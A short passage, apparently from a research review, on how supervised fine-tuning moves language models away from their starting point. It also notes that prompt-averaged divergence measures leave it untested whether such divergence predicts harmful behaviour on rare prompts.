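The choice of reference can reverse a ranking of training methods. Shenfeld and colleagues and *Sparse but Critical* found that supervised fine-tuning took models further from where they started, but two of Sullivan and Koller's three models wrote more legibly after it. Both findings can hold because training on written solutions can move a model away from its starting point and towards human language.

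All these measures also depend on the prompts. An average over mathematics problems does not limit what a policy does when someone asks it for help with a weapon. Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence on the new task predicted the loss of unrelated skills, which gives some hope that training changes behaviour on other prompts in a predictable way. None of the five studies tested whether divergence on ordinary prompts predicts harmful behaviour on rare ones.
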